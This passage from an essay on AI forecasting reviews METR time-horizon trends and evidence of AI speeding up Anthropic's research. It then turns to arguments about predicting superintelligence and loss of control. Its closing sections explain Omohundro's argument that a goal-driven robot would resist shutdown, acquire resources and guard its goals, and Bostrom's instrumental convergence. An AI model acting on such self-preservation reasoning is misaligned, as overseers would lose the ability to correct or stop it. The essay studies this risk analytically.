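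$$p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)$$

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the model's 50 percent time horizon: when t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80 percent.

The term "time horizon" is misleading because it measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

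In January 2026, METR (2026) published a new version with 228 tasks, up from 170. Its doubling times varied with the models included in the fit. The last two columns below follow from those doubling times. The final column starts from the 320 minutes METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in late 2025.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years after Opus 4.5 |
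|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1,600 hours |

A forecaster who extends METR's trend to late 2027 can get a horizon of less than two weeks of full-time human work or about nine months, depending on which doubling time they use. If growth had followed a single exponential throughout, the doubling times would be roughly equal. The shorter recent ones suggest that progress sped up, but the estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. For models since 2024, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days, compared with 89 for the new ones. The new version of the test raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55 percent and lowered that of one early GPT-4 by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. In March, METR also corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements,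 so the January figures are approximate.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, while one that grows with task difficulty would change the slope. This could happen if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

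In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tests an assumption that ErnestScribbler makes, that the time a task takes a human is a good measure of its difficulty. Fithian finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so some of the growth since then came from crossing this easier range.

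That can't explain all of it, because the best horizons still doubled about every four months between February and November 2025, when they were entirely above the flat stretch. They rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Opus 4.5. This doubling time is rough, since it rests on two models and METR's 95 percent range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. But it suggests that the long-run doubling time of 196 days is too long for the recent period, and that 89 days is perhaps a little too short.

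METR also found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the trend much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the kind of curve von Foerster fitted to population. The data up to then gave no sign of a finite-time singularity. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and the early part of such a curve gives little indication of where it will level off.

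### When the tasks run out

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model passes nearly every task, METR can tell that its horizon is long but can't measure it precisely, and the newest models fail few of METR's tasks. The January version of the task set included only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest.

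Running out of hard tasks is a different problem from a break in the trend. A chart with enough hard tasks would show a sharp slowdown in progress, but once the tasks run out, we can't tell from the chart whether progress is slowing, steady or accelerating. The scores may flatten even though the models keep improving, or a few lucky successes on the longest tasks may raise the estimate sharply.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. By the research group Epoch AI's figures, the best score was about 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, and growth since September 2024 has been about 14 points a year. The best public models' scores have therefore risen at a fairly steady rate, including during the months when METR's chart stopped being readable.

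The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that among the models METR tested, a difference of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the recent pace on METR's chart. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the conversion comes from the same models. The conversion also encourages people to extend the scale beyond the range where anyone has checked it. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate may be right, but it assumes that five points still correspond to a doubling above 16 hours.

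METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure", as the full title says. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

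The results may be uneven because companies train models by rewarding successful attempts, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's original tasks could also be checked this way, so the trend was steepest in the kind of work that is easiest to train for. Choosing a research direction is much harder to score. If an intelligence explosion depends on that ability, the trend in coding could continue for years without producing one.

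### Benchmarks and real research

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople posting METR's chart online as a sign that AI will soon replace much of human knowledge work. METR warns against this reading. Its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and its human completion times are for someone new to a project, who is slower than a colleague who already knows it.

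Using records from inside the AI companies, Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for badly posed tasks and faulty tools. Both figures are far below the 4 hours that Claude Mythos Preview reached on METR's tasks at the same success rate.

Naam uses these figures to judge *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its chart projected that by late 2026 they would complete tasks several months long. Naam concludes that the scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. He acknowledges that the group was using METR's scale and had warned that real work might differ a great deal. But people unfamiliar with the work may take up to ten times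 as long as an expert, which explains only part of a hundredfold gap.

A constant gap would only delay what was forecast. At one doubling every four months, even a 100-fold gap would take a little over two years to close. Naam therefore puts more weight on his claim that the gap is widening. He bases this claim on OpenAI's 80 percent horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

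OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate rose from March to October, from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long, so task length at 23 percent success more than doubled in seven months, which is compatible with METR's pace. Naam may still be right about 80 percent success, if agents have improved more at sometimes finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones.

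How reliable an agent must be depends on whether people check its work. A researcher can benefit from an agent that succeeds a third of the time by checking its work and discarding the failures. A loop that runs without people needs an agent that is much more reliable or can recognise its own failures. In OpenAI's results, agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to the research.

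### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. Todd extrapolated this trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for Good's loop). Six months of data is a thin basis for that conclusion. Growth must also slow as the share approaches 100 percent, and it will slow early if the last parts of the job are the hardest to automate.

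The share of work that AI leads doesn't tell us how much faster the work goes. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2.

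METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that the share is about 80 percent.

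Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. This is a sensible reason to withhold them, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment, and METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

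In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is the most dramatic number in the assessment, but also the weakest. Even if the answers were accurate, a person who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a small staff survey, partly because METR's own research showed that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

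The benchmark result is better evidence, but it has competing explanations. According to Infobae, METR itself pointed out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only one input, so this doesn't fully answer Imas and Garicano. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

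Catching up would help explain how Anthropic could speed up while the best public score on the Epoch index kept rising at its usual rate. Another reason is that METR could see models Anthropic had not released. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Public trends may therefore show a takeoff late, even if people measure them well.

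The Indian Express reports that three of these unreleased models finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. These dates don't necessarily mean that the generation time is very short, because a company can train several models side by side, and they don't show whether each model helped build the next.

If the rate of improvement did double, growth at Anthropic was faster than exponential for about a year. That is too short a period to show whether r in the growth equation is above 1. METR found the evidence strong enough to question Anthropic's safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

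### How forecasters responded

Some well-informed people had expected less. According to thezvi, METR's team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026. The same post puts METR's finding several months ahead of *AI 2027* and calls the scenario too slow, while Naam called it far too fast based on evidence from the same November.

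METR and Naam assess different things. *AI 2027* forecast both the length of tasks AI could complete and how much AI would speed up research, and it assumed the two would rise together. If METR and Naam are both roughly right, research at Anthropic has sped up about as much as the scenario required, although agents still can't be left alone with long tasks. This is possible because most of the speed-up comes from AI that assists people, as METR learned from Anthropic's staff. So far, the scenario has predicted the size of the speed-up well but how it would come about badly.

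After METR's report, the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano both moved their forecasts earlier, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below.

The trends count against the view that progress would have stalled by now. They don't test Vinge's claim about what happens once machines do the engineering, because people still directed the research in every period measured so far. Even METR, with far better access than other outsiders, looked only twelve months ahead when it searched for bottlenecks. It found no significant ones, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the investigation and said it was not confident in its answer.

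## Whether a smarter mind can be predicted

The usual argument for Vinge's claim is that we would have to be as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it will do. The argument doesn't depend on growth rates, so it would apply to a slow takeoff as much as to a fast one.

### The argument from chess

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a better player than you. If you could predict the exact move it would make in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as it does. So there must be positions in which you can't predict its move.

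Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, states the general version, that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes games like noughts and crosses, which anyone who learns the basic strategies can play perfectly, so a superintelligence could find no better moves. The principle also assumes that we predict without a machine's help. One reader objected that we could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper to find its next move. We could in principle, but it would take an unfeasible amount of time, and we would be running Deep Blue by hand rather than outguessing it.

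*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If someone could, they could make the same decisions themselves, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

This proof shows only that we cannot predict every decision. We might still predict most of them. A club player could guess 39 of a grandmaster's 40 moves and lose because of the one they missed. Yampolskiy concludes that we cannot "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even if we know its final goals, but he adds that statistical predictions can still do better than chance.

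The proof also assumes that the prediction comes from our own judgment. If a superintelligence announced its plans a week ahead and always kept to them, we could predict its actions without being nearly as smart. We would still need a reason to believe the announcements, and that may be hard to get.

Even when we can't predict an action, we may know a lot about it. Nobody could be sure where Deep Blue would move its knight, but everybody knew the knight would move in an L-shape, because the program made only legal moves. This is a problem for Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe. An unpredictable system would still be safe if every action open to it were safe. The proof doesn't establish whether anyone could restrict a superintelligence in this way.

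### Unsure of the move, sure of the result

Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew that it would try to win, because they had written the program to look for winning moves. As a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

Chess ratings let us put a number on the confident half. In the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

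$$E = 1/(1 + 10^{-D/400})$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Two equal players each expect 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The formula doesn't mention moves at all, so someone who had never learned the rules of chess could use it to forecast the winner.

We can separate the two kinds of forecast with a thought experiment. On each of Deep Blue's turns, you give a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each 5 percent. These forecasts are not very informative, but they are well calibrated, since over many such turns a move you gave 5 percent will come up about 5 percent of the time. A second player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves by a lottery that uses exactly your probabilities. Your forecasts of the two players' next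 moves are always the same, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

You would also react differently to a surprise. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you suspect the move is good for a reason you missed, and become more pessimistic. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you assume it has randomly picked a bad one, and become more hopeful.

Strictly speaking, these beliefs are inconsistent. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. If your forecasts for the two players match in every position, and you play the same way against both, then each possible game is as likely against one as against the other, so your chance of winning should be the same. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would notice this and correct its forecasts of Deep Blue's moves. You can't, because 40 moves with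 20 options each allow about $10^{52}$ sequences, not counting your replies. Your confidence about the result comes from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves, not from your forecasts of them.

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would face the same problem as people. As Arbital points out, a system that designs a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, what state it will be in or how it will act. The original system would have to reason about the results in more general terms, as Deep Blue's programmers did.

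### Outside the game

We can forecast the winner of a chess game because we know the stronger player's goal, we know that it is good at chess, and the rules don't change during the game. A superintelligence acting in the world would differ from the chess computer Deep Blue in all three respects, though more in some than in others.

Competence carries over best from chess, since a superintelligence is by definition very good at nearly all intellectual work. But Elo ratings come from the results of many games, and we would have no such record for a new superintelligence. We might expect it to get its way but be unable to say whether the chance was 0.91 or 0.99. Competence also has limits. Even the best chess player can't win with only a king left on the board. Vinge recalled once suggesting that, after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure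 success. In 1998 he granted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable. Yampolskiy quotes Nielsen's more general point that we can use the laws of physics to exclude some futures.

The laws of physics are the world's closest equivalent to the rules of chess. They stay fixed, but we don't know everything they allow. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't think of all its options in advance. In the strong form, the agent knows facts we don't, so we wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if we saw it. People in the eleventh century could have understood a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces, but if shown a sketch of an air conditioner, they would not have known why it should work.

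How well we can predict a smarter mind depends on how well we understand the domain in which it acts. Chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that even a superintelligence could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents, an example that Yampolskiy quotes. We understand human psychology much less well, and new ways to exploit it have often surprised people. We should therefore expect more surprises in how a superintelligence might influence people than in what it could do in chemistry.

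Cognitive uncontainability also makes it harder to keep an AI system safe by restricting what it can do. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that plays noughts and crosses, a game in which a person can always force a draw. The program uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The example is fanciful, but it illustrates that every computer is part of the physical world, so a list of a game's legal moves may leave out things the machine can do.

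However, we can sometimes predict what an agent will achieve without predicting how. If the eleventh-century householders had known that the maker of the strange device wanted to cool the house and was very good at such work, they could have predicted a cool house without understanding the sketch. This prediction depends on knowing what the maker wants.

The hardest condition to meet in predicting an AI system is knowing its goals. In an essay for a contest organised by the funder Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the idea that we needn't predict an AI system's behaviour so long as its goals match ours. They ask how we would know its goals. If a "goal" is just a summary of what the system tends to do, we can't know it without already knowing how the system behaves. If it is something the system learned in training, we may be wrong about what it learned. They imagine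 training a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. The robot gets good at this, but after its release it finds some red paint and starts painting the ground red. They accept that a known, built-in goal would solve the problem, but they regard such goals as a fantasy for the kinds of systems likely to reach general intelligence.

The charge of circularity goes too far, because past behaviour is evidence about future behaviour, and we learn what other people want by watching what they do. But this evidence can mislead us. Inside the labyrinth, a robot that wants to reach the red square behaves the same as one that wants red ground under it. They behave differently only once they have red paint, which the second robot could use on the ground where it stands. A superintelligence would have many options that no earlier system had, so its behaviour in training could fit several goals that would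 lead to very different results later.

If we don't know the goal, we can no longer say who will win. A strong chess program that was trying to lose would lose very reliably, so its rating alone would be little help in predicting the result. We could still rule out what is physically impossible, and we might recognise some of the agent's means. Yampolskiy quotes the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what it is for. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means. Bostrom added that if several independent agents were competing, we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour.

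### Goldfish, butterflies and people

Vinge often supported his claim by comparing humans with other animals. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, collected in Elon University's records of early predictions, he said the closest analogy to the arrival of smarter-than-human machines was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. He concluded that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He still used the comparison after his concessions in 1998. Orban reports in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that Vinge said in a 2008 interview that a goldfish couldn't understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. Vinge added that he probably believed more strongly than most people that we can't see beyond the event horizon.

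Hanson had objected in 1998 that this comparison places all minds on a single line and assumes that none of them can understand anything about a mind far above it. He thought the more important difference between humans and goldfish is that we have general language and can reason abstractly. Goldfish don't understand us because they seem unable to understand anything abstract. A mind that can reason abstractly and knows a lot about minds should be able to understand the general nature of a more capable one.

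He drew support from computer science, which distinguishes between restricted systems and general ones that can eventually compute a huge range of results. He claimed that some very stupid programs can understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. He admitted that understanding the most successful new minds might require concepts that nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop them or learn them from an explanation. He cited how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. He added that groups of people already understand things that none of their members understands alone.

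Hanson's reply is convincing about what we could eventually understand, but less so about what we could predict in time to act, because, as Vinge noted, the understanding might come slowly. If takeoff is fast, an explanation that takes people ten years to follow won't help them forecast events that take a month. A superintelligence might also choose not to explain itself, or might give us a false explanation.

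In the mailing-list discussion between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney gave a different reply, which doesn't depend on abstract thought. Insects probably understand nothing, so saying that they don't understand people tells us little. He suggested asking whether an insect's behaviour contains a model of the world that still works when humans are in it, and often it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, which also helps protect them from people who try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people very successfully. So even if we are like insects compared with a superintelligence, we may be able to predict the parts of its behaviour that matter to us.

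Finney's examples show that a much simpler creature can predict some of what a smarter one does, but they are not very reassuring. Cockroaches adapted to living with people through natural selection, not reasoning. Many generations of them died, and those whose instincts happened to suit human houses left more offspring. Those instincts did not prepare them for insecticide when people first invented it. They work for things people have done for a long time, but the worry about superintelligence is mostly that it would do something new.

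Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, but he gave a reason for his intuition. Several people on the list had proposed replacing "singularity" with "horizon", since a horizon recedes as one approaches it. In a message of 19 September, included in Finney and colleagues' selection of posts, Vinge replied that people could adapt to past horizons because human minds are flexible. He thought the coming change would very likely be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. He also doubted that "we" would cross the horizon. He imagined distributed computer systems in which some processes were as capable as a person, and expected them to do "weird things" to the idea of a self that persists through time.

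In a 1996 piece that he attached to his replies, Vinge described such a world in more detail. It contains billions of connected reasoning systems, many of them superhuman. Some merge to work on a very complex problem and then split into smaller minds, perhaps of human size. Competition is more like bacteria exchanging genes than a fight to the death, because the losers' knowledge survives in whatever comes next.

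This is a better argument for Vinge's view than the goldfish comparison. The chess forecast assumes one player whose goal stays the same throughout the game. If minds are constantly merging and splitting, we may not be able to say which agent will win, or even which agents there are. But Vinge described this world in a few paragraphs that any reader can follow, and even suggested that it needn't be cruel. If his description is roughly right, then Hanson was right that we can understand such minds in outline.

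### The track hypothesis

Bostrom's track hypothesis applies the reasoning about Deep Blue to the whole future. He expected superintelligent agents to have technology advanced enough to make the world conform to their values. These agents would be our creations, or possibly improved versions of us, so he thought we could influence their values. If nobody made a serious mistake, they would have their creators' values. To predict the end state, we would therefore need to work out what those creators are likely to value.

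Bostrom hoped that this would leave a fairly small number of possibilities, one for each value that many of the most influential people might plausibly hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value has an attractor, his term for the state of the world that contains as much of the valued thing as possible. He thought that once events were on track towards an attractor, they would inexorably reach it, and matter throughout the colonised region of space would take on whatever structure best serves the value.

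This is a conditional forecast of an end state. We would not have to predict the particular inventions or decisions that lead there, just as we don't have to predict Deep Blue's moves to know that it will probably win.

But knowing the value might not tell us much about the world that results. Bostrom gave the example of a universe with the greatest possible amount of pleasure. It might be very hard to calculate which physical structure that requires, and even if someone told us, we might be unable to imagine what the experiences in it would be like. He accepted that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, but denied that this would prevent us from making useful predictions about their behaviour.

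The hypothesis depends heavily on the creators passing on their values successfully. Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, except that it is hard to imagine why anyone would build one. That is a good reply if people choose a system's values and write them into it, but it is much weaker if the values come out of training, because developers could get something like the park benches without wanting them, as the owners of the labyrinth robot got a red floor. We could then no longer find the possible end states by listing what influential people care about, and the number of tracks might be very large.

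The hypothesis also requires that the values stay the same and that whoever holds them stays in control. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values, and that people who expect it to rebel and adopt a worthier goal are assuming it has a human psychology. His argument is reasonable for a single agent with a clear goal, but much weaker for Vinge's world of merging minds, or for a world where several superintelligences with different values have to compromise. If the assumptions fail, we can't use the method to predict the end state, but it still gives us a reason to care about the values of the first superintelligence and whether its developers can choose them.

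### Does intelligence come at the cost of predictability?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that more intelligent systems are generally less predictable. Intelligence depends heavily on the ability to predict. A system more intelligent than us uses better methods of prediction than ours, so we should find it harder to predict. They also argue that a system can't be very intelligent if a simpler one can easily predict it.

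In the chess example, greater skill makes some moves harder to predict, but it makes results easier to predict. Increasing the rating gap from 800 to 1,600 points raises the stronger player's expected score from 0.99 to 0.9999. Some moves also become easier to predict. Beginners can be hard to predict because there are so many ways to blunder, whereas a master is very likely to play the one good move when everybody can see it. Arbital notes that even an AI system less capable than a person may surprise us if it searches among options that people have difficulty exploring. Greater intelligence does reduce predictability when a smarter agent finds good actions that we overlook, but this only restates Vinge's Principle.

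Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also offer a more specific argument. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its deliberation (weighing reasons and making up its mind) before it has deliberated. Suppose a fairly simple procedure could predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system will behave safely. The system could run this procedure on itself and learn in advance how some of its deliberations will come out. That contradicts the assumption, so no such procedure can exist.

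The assumption is plausible if it means that we can't know everything about a decision before we make it, but a safety procedure doesn't need to predict the whole decision. Someone deliberating about dinner may not know whether they will choose pasta or ratatouille, but can be certain that they won't eat the plate. Similarly, if engineers build a heating controller that can't set the temperature above 25 degrees, the controller could in principle determine that it will stay within this limit before it selects a temperature. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider AI systems that can't run their own safety procedure, but object that nobody knows how to build one. A system like the controller doesn't need to be prevented from running the procedure.

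They concede that their argument does not rule out probabilistic predictions, since people often predict their own choices with high confidence. This does little to reassure them, because a merely plausible prediction would not justify risking human survival. They want predictions with a provable margin of error, and know of no reliable way to get them for systems likely to have general intelligence. They could be right to require this much evidence before building something dangerous even if their argument about deliberation is wrong.

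Another worry about probabilistic methods is based on the good regulator theorem of 1970. On one reading of the theorem, anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must have the same structure as that system. A machine that could control a superintelligence would then be about as complex as the superintelligence, and perhaps as dangerous. But a thermostat regulates a room without modeling every air molecule, because it only needs to track the temperature. How complex a controller has to be depends on what we want it to control.

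### What undecidability adds

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This seems at first to give a rigorous version of the strong unpredictability claim. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021, according to Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that Turing's result also rules out a general test of whether AI is safe.

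No test can correctly judge the safety of every AI system. For any program, we could build an AI system that runs it and starts to hurt people if the program ever stops, but is otherwise harmless. A test that worked for every AI system would therefore also tell us whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no test can do that for every program. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, a more general result of the same type, which implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will show some particular behaviour, unless all programs show it or none do.

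These theorems are about methods that must work for every program, and they don't prevent us from checking a particular one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same proof rules out a general test of whether a program behaves like a calculator, because someone could write a program that adds correctly only if some other program stops. Engineers still make reliable calculators because they write programs that are simple enough to check, rather than trying to find out what an arbitrary program does. If they can't tell whether a design works, they can choose a different one.

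Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the result has consequences for AI. A highly intelligent system can probably carry out any computation if it has enough storage, and they cite a 2023 paper that shows this for language models with an external memory. They conclude that the system's developers must show that it is predictable, because complex computations are unpredictable by default. But even if a system can run any program, its safety need not depend on what the program does. For example, an ordinary computer can run any program that fits in its memory, and we can still know that it won't catch fire when a program stops.

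Yampolskiy also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. Wolfram argued that some complex processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a similar gap between detail and outline in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some irreducible automata became predictable when they ignored the small-scale detail. They built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals without following every cell.

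Nobody has shown that a superintelligence would be predictable in outline like these automata, or that a company could build one as easy to check as a calculator. Developers train large AI systems and then test how they behave, instead of writing each step so that someone can verify it. The theorems don't rule out a different approach, but they do mean that developers can't expect to build whatever works best and then rely on a universal test for whether it is safe.

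## Loss of control as a predicted failure

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems. Good implied that this could happen when he added the proviso that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile. But we can't predict it using the reasoning about Deep Blue, which requires knowing what the stronger player is trying to achieve.

There are two ways around this problem. One is to look for steps that would help an agent achieve almost any goal, such as preventing people from switching it off. The other is to examine what kinds of unintended goals AI training tends to produce.

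### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a robot that plays chess to make the argument about useful steps. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In the talk that accompanied the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, set out the reasoning about shutdown:

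1. The robot picks the actions that are most likely to achieve its goal, which is to play chess.
2. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess.
3. The robot therefore gives a very low value to any action that lets someone turn it off.
4. If it can find a way to prevent the shutdown, it will use it.

The robot would not need a built-in fear of death to resist being switched off. The same reasoning suggests that it would acquire resources, since more energy and computing power would help it play better, and that it would protect its goal from changes. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until someone gives it the goal of burning them. By the agent's original standards, this change is a disaster, so the agent has a reason to prevent it.

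Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands the argument about shutdown. The argument is simple, but it has conditions that are easy to overlook. The goal has to extend into the future, because a robot that cares only about the current game loses nothing if its owner unplugs it afterwards. Resisting also has to gain the robot more games than it takes up. Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on, and resisting would take the time of 50 games and have an 80 percent chance of working. Resisting then gains it about 750 games. But if the owner wants to turn the robot off for an hour to install a better chess program, the robot would serve its own goal better by letting her.

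### Predicting means without knowing ends

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this reasoning into a general method of prediction. He first defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Even so, he listed three ways to predict what such an agent would do. We might know which goal its designers successfully gave it, which is how his track hypothesis works. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it might have inherited that person's motives. Or we might work out which means would be useful for a wide range of goals, even if we know almost nothing about the agent's own.

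The third method relies on instrumental convergence, and Bostrom named five means that it covers:

- *Self-preservation*, because an agent that still exists can usually do more for its goal.
- *Keeping its final goals unchanged*, because a future self with other goals would stop working towards the present ones.
- *Better thinking*, because it leads to better decisions.
- *Better technology*, because it achieves more with the same inputs.
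- *Resources*, because almost every project needs matter, energy and time.

Resources are useful even for a modest goal. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check its count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would keep checking as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

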